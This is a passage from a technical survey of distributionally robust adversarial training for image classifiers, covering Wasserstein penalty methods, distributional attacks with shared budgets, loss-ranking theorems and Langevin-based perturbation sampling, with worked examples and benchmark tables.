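Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, L_F is the smoothness constant of F, and Δ bounds the gap between F's starting value and its lowest value. M bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input, and η is how far the inner search may fall short of the maximum. Running 100 times as many updates cuts the first term tenfold but doesn't change the second, which grows as γ approaches L.

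The theorem guarantees a small average gradient, so training approaches a stationary point of F. Existing theory gives no stronger guarantee for ordinary training of a non-convex model, and the rate is the same. If the loss is convex in θ, the algorithm converges to the minimum.

ReLU networks have no finite L, because their gradient jumps at each kink. For example, with the loss |z|, which is the sum of two ReLUs, and a data point at 0, the penalised loss |z| − γz² has two equal peaks at ±1/(2γ) for every γ > 0. Raising γ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them.

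The NP-hardness result mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion, but less directly than Sinha and colleagues suggest. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, in a ReLU network whose input perturbations must stay inside a box. This is the pointwise problem, without a transport penalty. The proof also uses specially built networks, so it doesn't establish how hard finding the worst perturbation is for a typical trained network.

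To stay within the theory, they recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. The two pieces meet at zero with the same slope.

### The early experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on MNIST, using a small convolutional network with ELUs and 15 steps of inner ascent. They set γ to 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, or about 0.37. After training, they measured the average squared distance their adversary had moved the images. They used the square root of that average as ε for the comparison methods, which were ordinary training, the fast gradient method, its iterated version and PGD training.

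All five networks classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, so training for this level of robustness barely reduced accuracy on them. Under small PGD attacks, the penalised method made the fewest errors, even when the attack limited the largest pixel change rather than the Euclidean distance used in training. The penalised loss was strongly concave at 98% of the training points. This supports the theory well, although the theorem requires concavity everywhere and throughout training.

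When the penalty coefficient was halved to about 0.18, strong concavity failed at more than 10% of the training points, and the differences between methods shrank. Networks trained against large changes in the maximum-pixel norm then did better than the penalised network under large attacks. The penalised network still did better on unaltered images and against attacks too small to see.

A reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the reading of Q as a change in conditions. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart while the algorithm altered each predicted next state, again subject to a penalty. Episodes lasted at most 400 steps. With a pole twice as heavy, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for one trained normally. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 399 and 190. These changes in physics are not worst cases in any Wasserstein ball,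 so the result shows useful robustness beyond what the theory guarantees, though only in one simple environment.

### Is the guarantee too weak to matter?

Sinha and colleagues concede that the user cannot choose the radius and that the guarantee holds only for small radii. They describe their method as "another heuristic" when the adversary's budget is large.

The loss of control over the radius is the easier problem. In the worked example, raising γ from 1 to 4 shrinks the radius from 1 to 1/7, and for a network the radius also drifts as θ changes. But the slope of the dual expression γε² + E[φγ] with respect to γ is the budget ε² minus the adversary's average squared perturbation. Training can therefore raise γ when the adversary exceeds the budget and lower it when the adversary stays below it. With a budget of 1/9 and γ = 1, the average squared perturbation in the example is 1, so γ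 should rise until it settles at 2.

This adjustment works smoothly only if the amount of transport the adversary uses varies smoothly with the penalty coefficient, as it does under strong concavity. In the four-point example with p = 2, the adversary uses 0.0125 when the coefficient is slightly above 4 and 0.075 when it is slightly below. The budget, 0.0625, lies between these values, and an algorithm that moves each example to a single point cannot use exactly that amount at any coefficient.

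The restriction to small budgets is more serious. Under strong concavity with the squared distance as cost, the altered input satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖∇ₓℓ(θ; x, y)‖ / (2γ − L).

This follows because the gradient at x̂ must equal 2γ(x̂ − x) and can differ from the gradient at x by at most L‖x̂ − x‖. For the loss z²/2, L = 1 and γ can be arbitrarily close to ½, so the theory covers any radius. "Small" therefore means small relative to the curvature of the loss, and for deep networks the worst curvature may be enormous.

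Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) press this objection in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, noting that even the simpler constant bounding how fast a network's output changes is NP-hard to compute, and that known upper bounds reach about 10⁶ for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If L were that large and γ equalled L, an input with a gradient of length 1 could move by at most a millionth, and training would barely differ from ordinary training.

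The MNIST measurements suggest that such bounds are far too pessimistic for a small smooth network, since a penalty of 0.37 was enough to ensure concavity at nearly every training point. At half that penalty, however, concavity failed at more than a tenth of them. The guarantee also depends on the norm. The squared maximum-pixel distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so it does not add curvature in every direction, and the theorem does not apply to the threat that image classifiers most often face. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for this case. The objection is therefore right about deep image classifiers at the radii people usually test, even if it overstates the problem for small networks.

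### Coordinating the perturbations

When γ is below L/2, the penalised loss can have several peaks, and gradient ascent from the original input, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call particle ascent, may climb the wrong one. Their alternative uses cyclical monotonicity, a property that the best set of perturbations must have even when the loss is not concave. It means that exchanging destinations among the examples cannot reduce the total squared distance moved.

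Their counterexample has two peaks in the plane, of heights 200 and 500, and a penalty γ = 3. Particle ascent sends the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower peak, and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. The squared distances add up to 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would reduce this to 28.0 without changing the total loss. The Monge gap is the average squared distance that could be saved by reassigning destinations in this way. The penalised loss that particle ascent reaches falls short of the best possible by at least γ times this gap.

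They propose two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent (MPA), follows each round of gradient ascent by assigning every example the altered input in the batch that gives it the highest penalised loss. Several examples may share the same input. In the counterexample, both points move to the higher peak, which raises the first point's penalised loss from about 126 to 415. They prove that, as the batch grows, MPA comes arbitrarily close to the global maximum with probability approaching 1, for any positive γ. Removing the condition on γ is impressive, but a batch of 256 images in 3,072 dimensions is far from that limit.

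The other remedy, ICNN-DRO, learns one map that perturbs every input. The map is the gradient of an input-convex neural network, whose output is convex in its input because the weights between its layers are positive and its activations are convex and increasing. Gradients of convex functions are cyclically monotone. The idea comes from Brenier's theorem. If the starting distribution has a density, the map to another distribution that minimises the average squared distance moved is the gradient of a convex function. Training alternates between improving the map and updating the classifier.

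In *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already approximated the adversary's transport map with an unconstrained network to generate worst-case samples beyond the training points. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a directly trained version of that approach as a baseline.

The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained first on clean images and then for 50 more epochs with each robust method. The penalised methods used γ = 30. PGD training and the test-time attacks used a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

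| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 81.9% |
| PGD, pointwise | 90.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% |
| Particle ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 79.2% |
| Unconstrained map | 89.5% | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| MPA | 91.4% | 54.5% | 83.2% |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.8% |

Under AutoAttack, ICNN-DRO was almost nine percentage points more accurate than particle ascent, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Its accuracy under PGD, a weaker attack, was only 0.4 points higher than under AutoAttack, so uninformative gradients were probably not causing PGD to fail. Both new methods also beat ordinary training on images with added noise, blur or weather effects. But on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, ordinary training reached 87.1% accuracy and ICNN-DRO reached 82.6%. The learned map took about three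 times as long to train as particle ascent and six times as long as PGD training.

The comparison with PGD training is uneven, because the adversaries faced different limits. The pointwise adversary could move every image by 0.5 without penalty. At γ = 30 the same move incurs a penalty of 7.5, so the adversary benefits only if the move raises the loss by more than that, and cross-entropy is only 6.9 when the correct label has a probability of 0.001. The comparison among penalised methods is fairer. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for a state-of-the-art training pipeline, so the figures compare ways of solving the inner problem and are not record results for CIFAR-10.

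Wasted transport is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The Monge gap for particle ascent was about 0.0008, which at γ = 30 reduces the adversary's penalised loss by only 0.024. Another baseline, which samples perturbations at random, had a gap seven times as large yet scored higher under AutoAttack, at 50.4%. Photographs are also too far apart for many useful exchanges. Two images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel value are 5.5 apart, and a jump of that length would incur a penalty of more than 900. Most images should therefore keep their own perturbations under MPA. MPA also had 30 ascent steps, compared with 20 for particle ascent. The contrast between the two learned maps is better evidence that convexity helps, since the networks had the same depth and width. However, the convex map initially left every image almost unchanged, which may have made it easier to train.

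## Small budgets, distributional attacks and the choice of loss

Duality gives the exact worst-case loss, but it needs a separate search around every example. When ε is small, a simpler formula uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Let V(ε) be the worst-case expected loss over the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, so that V(0) is the clean risk. Choose q so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

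V(ε) = V(0) + εΥ + o(ε), where Υ = ( E[ g^q ] )^(1/q).

Here g is the fastest rate at which the loss on an example can rise as its input moves. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, g is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and if distance is Euclidean, g is the gradient's length. The error o(ε) shrinks faster than ε.

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues proved the formula for 1 < p < ∞ in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020), assuming a differentiable loss whose gradient does not grow too fast. Bai and colleagues adapted the formula to image classifiers in 2023 and included p = ∞.

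The formula comes from asking how far the adversary should move each input. Moving an input a short distance r raises its loss by at most about g·r. The adversary therefore maximises E[g·r] while keeping E[rᵖ] at or below εᵖ. Hölder's inequality gives a maximum of εΥ, which the adversary reaches by moving each input a distance

r = ε(g/Υ)^(q−1).

In the earlier example with loss z²/2 and a single data point at 1, the gradient is 1. At a radius of 1/3, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.83, and the exact value is 0.89. The 0.06 difference is the second-order term, ε²/2.

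### A penalty on the input gradient

For small ε, training against a Wasserstein adversary is close to ordinary training with a penalty on the steepness of the loss. The order p of the Wasserstein distance determines how the penalty combines the gradient sizes of different examples. Suppose two equally weighted images have loss gradients of size 1 and 3, and ε = 0.1.

| Order p | What Υ measures | Υ | Distances the two images move |
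|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Average gradient | 2 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| 2 | Root mean square gradient | 2.24 | 0.045 and 0.134 |
| 1 | Largest gradient | 3 | 0 and 0.2 |

A lower order puts more of the penalty on the steepest examples.

The last row needs caution because the theorem excludes p = 1. An adversary of order 1 can move a little mass a long way, so the gradient at the data may understate the threat. For example, the zero-one loss has zero gradient everywhere off the decision boundary, but in the earlier four-point example the order-1 adversary produced an error of 10% at ε = 0.01, a slope of 10. For p = 1 the correct slope is the largest increase in loss per unit distance from any data point to any other input, which equals the largest gradient only for some losses, such as linear ones.

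For linear regression with squared loss and p = 2, one more term makes the expansion exact. Bartl and colleagues cite the known result that, when only the features can move, the worst-case loss is (√MSE + ε‖a‖)², where MSE is the mean squared error, a is the vector of coefficients and ‖a‖ is the norm dual to the one that measures the moves. If moves are measured by the largest change to any feature, ‖a‖ is the sum of absolute coefficients, and the problem becomes the square-root LASSO, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero.

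Their theorem also implies that, if a single model minimises clean risk, switching from it to the best robust model lowers the worst-case loss only by an amount of order ε². Under further smoothness conditions, the best parameters shift in proportion to ε. Clean risk is flat at its minimum, so this shift also raises clean risk only by order ε². Comparing the benefit of robust training with the increase in clean risk therefore requires terms beyond first order. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the expansion to later terms.

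### An attack with an uneven budget

The formula for r also gives an attack, in which Bai and colleagues move every input in its steepest direction by a distance proportional to g^(q−1). For p = 2, the distance is proportional to g. For p = ∞, the exponent is zero, so every input moves by ε. If distance is measured by the largest pixel change, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, and the attack becomes the fast gradient sign method.

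The stronger version of the attack takes many small steps, recomputing the gradients and projecting the altered test set back into the Wasserstein ball after each one. At p = ∞ this is PGD. For finite p the images share a budget, so the attack has to compute Υ and the projection over the whole dataset.

This sharing makes the choice of loss much more important. For a two-class network, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two scores has size 1 − p_y, the same factor that MART uses to emphasise difficult images. If the score gap is equally sensitive to changes in both images, an order-2 attack on cross-entropy moves an image whose correct label has probability 0.1 eighteen times as far as one at 0.95, even though the network already misclassifies the first image. In a pointwise attack, moving misclassified images doesn't reduce how far the others can move, because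 each image has its own limit.

To fix this, Bai and colleagues modify an existing loss, the difference of logits ratio. A logit is the raw score that a network gives a label before converting scores to probabilities. For a correctly classified image the loss is

−(correct logit − second-highest logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first label correct, this is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so scaling a network's logits does not weaken the attack. The rectified version sets both the loss and its gradient to 0 for every misclassified image, so the attack uses its budget only on images that the network still classifies correctly.

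Bai and colleagues compared the losses on networks from RobustBench, using 50 attack steps. The table gives average accuracy at a radius of 8/255 for the largest pixel change and 1/2 for Euclidean distance.

| Attack | Largest pixel change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
| Order 2, difference of logits ratio | 79.0% | 78.7% |
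| Order 2, rectified ratio | 45.5% | 61.7% |

Although the order-2 adversary is stronger, three of the four attacks with unrectified losses left accuracy higher than AutoAttack did, so they used their budget poorly. With the rectified loss, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. Networks that rank highly for pointwise robustness are therefore considerably weaker against a shared budget.

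### A bound that is accurate only in the limit

Bai and colleagues also used the expansion to estimate robust accuracy without running a strong attack. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. Turning a correct prediction into a wrong one should raise the loss by about W − C. The adversary can raise the average loss by only about εΥ, so the estimate is

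loss of accuracy ≤ εΥ / (W − C) + o(ε).

Suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy, C = 0.2, W = 2.2 and εΥ = 0.1. Ignoring the o(ε) term, the adversary can lower accuracy by at most five percentage points, to 85%. For the largest architecture timed, computing this bound took 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack.

The result does not certify accuracy at any particular radius, although they describe it as a certified bound. The theorem gives no size for the o(ε) term, which may be negligible at ε = 1/255 but decisive at 8/255. For example, if a loss is zero up to a distance of 0.01 from a data point and then rises steeply, its gradient at the point is zero, so the formula predicts no damage at any radius. A pointwise adversary with ε = 0.02 can still do a great deal of damage. ReLU networks can have many such kinks close to the data.

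The proof also assumes that no attack in the ball moves the distribution of correctly classified images by more than a vanishing fraction of ε. This is hard to satisfy, because an attack that shifts every image by ε without changing any prediction violates it.

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the bound failed for some networks at a radius of 8/255. The supposed lower bound was higher than the networks' accuracy under a pointwise attack, which is an upper bound on the true value. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the results are asymptotic and warn against using them at larger radii. The estimate is useful for screening many models quickly.

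### Fine-tuning against the order-2 adversary

Bai and colleagues used the same attack for training in 2025. They started from the TRADES objective and replaced its pointwise adversary with an order-2 adversary. The attack maximises the rectified loss, but the parameter update uses cross-entropy, because the rectified loss gives no gradient for misclassified images, which matter most for training.

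A shared budget is awkward for training in small batches. Υ depends on the whole training set and changes after every update. Their solution estimates it from a random tenth of the training images and gives each batch the budget

ε_B = ε · Υ_B / Υ,

where Υ_B is the value for that batch. Batches with steeper losses get more. If the parameters stayed fixed and Υ were exact, the batch attacks would together meet the overall limit.

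They applied the method to five networks from RobustBench, at 8/255, for at most 20 epochs. They either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added slight noise to all the parameters and trained the whole network. The table gives the best result for each network, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training data | Clean accuracy | Under pointwise attack | Under order-2 attack |
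|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, TRADES (2019) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Extra photographs (2020) | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

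Every network gained accuracy under the order-2 attack and lost between 1.0 and 3.6 points of clean accuracy. Pointwise robustness improved only for the two networks that had seen no extra data. The other three lost some pointwise robustness, possibly because they had learned from far more images than the 40,000 used for fine-tuning. The choice of layers also mattered, since training only the last layer of the 2019 TRADES network made both kinds of robustness worse.

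The estimate of Υ uses about 4,000 images for every batch of 512. This is practical on CIFAR-10, but a tenth of a dataset of 20 million images would be far too many, so larger datasets would need to sample a smaller fraction. A more serious reservation is that the test used the same kind of order-2 attack as the training, and a stronger one now exists.

### Choosing which images to attack

The gradient attack moves each image to one new position. Moving an image only part of the way to the decision boundary uses budget and raises the loss on that image, but causes no error. Le and colleagues avoid this waste by separating the search for errors from the division of the budget.

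For each correctly classified image, their search considers the highest-scoring wrong labels (three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet) and takes up to 16 steps of size ε/4 towards each. If the prediction changes, the search repeatedly halves the last step to locate the boundary more precisely. It keeps the nearest error it finds. A linear program then determines how much of each image's probability mass to move, which is the earlier knapsack problem with estimated rather than exact distances. The solution splits the mass of very few images, so nearly all the gain comes from choosing the right images and moving them no further than necessary.

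The next table compares attacks on one ResNet-18 per dataset. The radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.6% | 65.5% | 52.9% |
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 55.5% | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| Order 2, gradient attack | 46.7% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Order 2, gradient attack with refined candidates and optimised mass | 31.4% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
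| Order 2, new search with optimised mass | 25.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

For p = ∞, optimising the mass changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, as expected when each image has its own limit. Across all 18 networks tested, the new search gave the lowest accuracy at p = 2, averaging 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet. At p = 1 the averages were 18.0%, 2.8% and 8.8%, though candidates from an existing attack did slightly better on CIFAR-100. The best CIFAR-10 network had 42.6% accuracy at p = 2, compared with 93.7% on unaltered images.

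The tests included the two networks from the fine-tuning experiment that had trained on synthetic images. Before fine-tuning, they scored 53.2% and 52.1% under the gradient attack, but 35.2% and 34.7% under the new attack. These drops of about 17 to 18 points are several times larger than the gains from fine-tuning, 4.9 and 3.8 points, so it is uncertain how much of those gains would remain under the stronger attack.

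### When cross-entropy ranks models wrongly

Suppose an algorithm could compute the worst-case cross-entropy exactly. Choosing the model with the lower value might still mean choosing the one with more errors. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks models by their worst-case error only if it has the form

b_y + a · (zero-one loss), with a > 0,

where b_y may depend on the label. "Always" means for every finite dataset, every positive radius and every pair of scoring functions, the functions that assign a score to each label. Cross-entropy does not have this form, because it distinguishes between correct predictions.

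Classifiers with the same robust error can differ in worst-case cross-entropy. For example, a classifier might give label 1 a score of t and label 2 a score of 0, whatever the input. If every example has label 1 and t > 0, it makes no errors under any perturbation, so its robust error is zero. Its worst-case cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−t)), which is lower at t = 3 (0.05) than at t = 0.1 (0.64).

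A second theorem shows that the ranking can reverse almost completely. For every positive radius and every order p, there are a dataset and two models such that the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy has a robust error arbitrarily close to 100%, while the other has zero robust error. To illustrate the proof's construction with numbers, suppose all the data lie at one point with label 1, and p = 2.

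- Model A gives scores of (5, 0) everywhere except at a single input 1.05ε away, where the scores are tied at (0, 0). A tie counts as an error. The adversary can afford to move 90% of the mass there, so the robust error is 90%. The worst-case cross-entropy is 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.62.
- Model B gives scores of (0.1, 0) everywhere. Its robust error is 0% and its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.64.

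The same construction works at every radius, because changing ε only changes where the tied input has to be. However, the ranking of a given pair of models need not reverse at every radius.

The theorems cover all measurable scoring functions, including those like A that jump at a single point. Neural networks are continuous, so none can equal A exactly, but a large enough ReLU network could replace the jump with a very narrow spike. The theorems do not establish that ordinary training produces such networks, or how often two trained networks are ranked in the wrong order. They also concern comparisons between models, not the best possible model. In the example, raising B's score from 0.1 to 5 cuts its cross-entropy to 0.007, well below A's, and minimising worst-case cross-entropy over all functions would give a model that makes no errors.

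Cross-entropy also still limits the number of errors. A wrong prediction gives the correct label a probability of at most ½, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.69. Hence

robust error ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / 0.69.

A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of about 10% or less. Model A's is 0.62, which is so high that the guarantee is almost uninformative.

Le and colleagues looked for the same disagreement among trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared one ResNet-18 with eight others on the full test set, and one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy at every order tested. They also picked out single test images for which one network was wrong and the other was right at every candidate point, yet the wrong one had the lower cross-entropy. With ten classes, a wrong prediction can have a loss as low as 0.69 if another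 label gets only slightly more probability than the true one, while a correct prediction can have a loss of nearly 2.3 if the probability is spread almost evenly. The full test set comparison is more informative because they chose the single images to show the effect. In both comparisons, the worst-case values come from a finite set of candidate inputs, so they are estimates of the true maxima.

### Separate objectives for attack and training

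In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) found a related problem within a single classifier. Suppose an attacker can produce either of two predictions for an image with ten possible labels. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 0.11 and no other label exceeds 0.10. In the second, the correct label has 0.49 and a wrong label has 0.51. Only the second prediction is an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.7, compared with 2.2 for the first. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first and misses the error.

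Their solution gives the attacker and the learner different objectives. The attacker maximises

max over j ≠ y of [ f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f_j is the score for label j. This quantity is the negative of the classification margin. If its maximum is positive, the attacker has found an error. If the maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation causes one. The learner then minimises cross-entropy at the attacker's chosen input. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the learner does not minimise what the attacker maximises. In practice the attack, called BETA, runs one gradient search for each wrong label and keeps the best result, so it needs nine searches per CIFAR-10 image.

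When adversarial training replaces the zero-one loss with cross-entropy, the inequality above still bounds robust error if the inner maximum is exact. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that this replacement removes all guarantees, but their example does show that the input with the highest cross-entropy may be the wrong one to train on.

The clearest benefit in their tests was less robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then falls. For a ResNet-18 trained with 10-step PGD, accuracy against the same attack fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end. With 10-step BETA training, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. Under a stronger version of PGD with an adaptive step size, however, the PGD-trained network's accuracy dropped by 1.7 points, and the best checkpoints of the two methods were almost equal. As an attack, BETA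 came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on leading RobustBench networks with far fewer steps. An existing attack that also targets each wrong label did equally well or very slightly better, so BETA's main advantage is its simplicity.

Attacking the margin is exact only when each image has its own limit. With a shared budget, maximising the average negative margin can waste some of the budget on images that are already misclassified or too far from the decision boundary to become so. The second misalignment theorem also covers the margin loss. A distributional attacker can use the margin to find nearby errors, but has to count errors when deciding how to split the budget between images, as Le and colleagues do.

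## Adversarial training as a problem with infinitely many constraints

A gradient attack returns one altered input for each image, with no guarantee that it is the worst one. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, replaced the search for a single point with a choice of probability density over all the allowed perturbations. They start from the min-max objective for the pointwise adversary. Write Δ for the set of allowed perturbations, and give every example a ceiling t(x, y) that its loss must not exceed:

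minimise E[ t(x, y) ] over θ and t, subject to ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ t(x, y) for every example and every δ in Δ.

The smallest upper bound that satisfies the constraints is the largest loss over perturbations in Δ, so this problem has the same solutions as the min-max objective. It is a semi-infinite program, with one constraint for each allowed perturbation of each example.

### From multipliers to a density

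Fix the network, take one example, and write ℓ(δ) for its loss at x + δ. With a multiplier λ(δ) ≥ 0 for each constraint, the Lagrangian is

t + ∫ λ(δ)[ ℓ(δ) − t ] dδ = t( 1 − ∫ λ(δ) dδ ) + ∫ λ(δ) ℓ(δ) dδ.

Since t can take any value, the minimum over t is minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to 1. When they do, they form a probability density, because they are also non-negative, and the remaining term is the average loss under that density. The dual problem is therefore to find, for each example, the density λ(δ | x, y) with the highest average loss.

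Suppose only three perturbations are possible, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest ceiling on all three losses is 0.9. The multipliers are three nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the dual maximises 0.2λ₁ + 0.5λ₂ + 0.9λ₃. The best choice puts all the weight on the third perturbation, which again gives 0.9.

For a continuous loss, the equality of the two problems also has a short direct proof. The average loss never exceeds the maximum, and concentrating the density closely enough around the worst perturbation brings the average arbitrarily close to the maximum.

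The average loss is linear in λ, however complicated the network. Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage over the original non-concave search, but a linear problem can still be too large to solve. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so splitting the allowed range of each in half gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, and even this crude version of the dual needs a weight for every cell. The two problems also have the same optimal value, so computing the dual's value exactly is as hard as finding the largest loss.

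Every density on Δ gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the adversary could choose that density. A low average loss under sampled perturbations therefore does not certify that the worst-case loss is low. For Wasserstein balls, by contrast, every transport penalty γ gives an upper bound.

### The optimal density and a worked example

Robey and colleagues derive a formula for densities that are square-integrable, meaning that ∫ λ² is finite. Their proof adds a cap on this integral, which stops the density from concentrating on too small a region. With a multiplier μ for the condition that λ integrates to 1, and a multiplier s/2 for the cap, the quantity to maximise is

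∫ [ ℓ(δ)λ(δ) − μλ(δ) − (s/2)λ(δ)² ] dδ.

At each δ this is a quadratic in λ(δ), and its largest value over λ(δ) ≥ 0 is at

λ(δ) = max( 0, ℓ(δ) − μ ) / s.

Perturbations with a loss below the threshold μ get no probability. The others get probability in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ. The smoothing constant s determines the threshold, because the density must integrate to 1. (The paper writes γ for s.)

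If the loss equals δ, with δ between 0 and 1, the largest loss is 1. The region under max(0, δ − μ) is a triangle with area (1 − μ)²/2, which must equal s. For s up to ½, the threshold μ is therefore 1 − √(2s), and the mean loss is 1 − √(2s)/3.

| Density on [0, 1] | Threshold μ | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 0.5 |
| s = 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 |
| s = 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.933 |
| s = 0.0002 | 0.98 | 0.993 |

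As s shrinks, the density moves towards the worst perturbation. Robey writes the limit as a point mass there, which is no longer a density.

### Whether training needs the worst perturbation

Robey and colleagues conclude that solving the robust problem does not require finding worst-case perturbations. In the example, every density puts all its probability on values of δ below 1, so none has a mean loss of 1. The mean loss approaches 1 as s shrinks, so 1 is the supremum but not a maximum.

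Their proposition nevertheless states that the formula solves the original problem for some positive s. The proof assumes that a best density exists and then sets the cap above that density's squared integral. In the example, no best density exists, and the formula solves only the capped problem. Moro and Chamon (2024), in *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning*, avoid this difficulty by writing a supremum. They apply the idea to networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, and require the expected squared error in the equation to stay below a limit for every square-integrable distribution of test points.

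A density that maximises the mean loss does exist when the largest loss occurs over a region with positive volume. The zero-one loss meets this condition whenever the errors occupy a positive volume of Δ, since any density confined to the errors has a mean loss of 1. Cross-entropy usually has no such region.

Training can tolerate a small shortfall, so the missing maximum matters little. The larger difficulty is that a density can replace the exact worst point only by concentrating near it, and finding that region is already the problem in gradient attacks. In the example, a mean loss of 0.99 requires s = 0.00045, and the density then covers only the top 3% of the interval.

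Robey and colleagues do not compute the right μ and s for each image. They set μ to zero, which makes the density proportional to the loss, and they call this version over-smoothed. In the example it is the row with s = 0.5, where the mean loss is a third below the maximum. The mean loss under this density is always

A + V/A,

where A and V are the average and variance of the loss under uniform random perturbations. In high dimensions V can be tiny. If the loss is the average of n separate values, each between 0 and 1, the over-smoothed mean is ½ + 1/(6n). For n = 3,072 this is 0.50005, when the maximum is still 1. Faithful sampling from the over-smoothed density would then be almost the same as adding uniform noise. Network losses have a different shape, and some rise steeply enough in a few directions to do better, but nothing in the theory ensures it.

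### The Langevin sampler

To draw perturbations, Robey and colleagues use Langevin Monte Carlo, a random walk that drifts towards regions of higher density. The walk needs only the gradient of the log density. This is convenient because the constant that makes the density integrate to 1 disappears from that gradient. Each step is

δ ← Π( δ + η · sign( ∇ log ℓ(δ) + √(2ηT) ξ ) ),

where Π is the projection used in PGD, η is the step size, ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution and T is a temperature that controls the amount of noise. The Laplace distribution is what leads to the sign in their derivation. Gaussian noise leads to a step along the gradient itself.

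At T = 0 the noise disappears and the update becomes PGD, because the gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, which has the same signs when the loss is positive. A single noise-free step is the fast gradient sign method. The paper's algorithm listing omits the sign and adds the noise directly to δ, so without noise it is projected ascent along the gradient itself.

The temperature T also changes the density that the walk converges to, which is proportional to ℓ^(1/T) with Gaussian noise, plain gradients and very small steps. At T = 1 this is the over-smoothed density. Lowering T to 0.01 raises the mean loss in the one-dimensional example from 0.667 to 0.99.

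Robey and colleagues used very little noise in their experiments. They tried values of the noise coefficient √(2ηT) from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and found that robustness began to fall above 10⁻⁴, the value they used for CIFAR-10. The PGD training they compared against took steps of 2/255, nearly 80 times that value. If the noise enters as in the algorithm listing, ten steps of noise typically move a pixel by 0.0004, while the allowed change is 0.031. The method that worked best is therefore much closer to PGD than to sampling from the over-smoothed density.

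It is hard to credit the sampling for any improvement over PGD, because the method also searched for perturbations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as TRADES does, instead of cross-entropy, and held the clean risk below a limit. Robey and colleagues plotted perturbations of MNIST images along the two directions in which the images vary most, and those from their sampler had a different spread from PGD's. They took this as a sign that the sampler's perturbations were stronger, but spread does not measure loss, and the different search objective could explain the difference in spread.

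### Augmentation and DRO as choices of density

Random data augmentation corresponds to a density fixed in advance. For example, adding Gaussian noise to every training image uses the same density whatever the network's loss. Robey and colleagues extend the comparison to methods that blank out random patches of an image or replace them with patches from another image, when δ can stand for a general transformation. In the one-dimensional example, uniform augmentation has a mean loss of 0.5. Sampling from the uniform density takes almost no computation, but the density does not adapt as the network changes.

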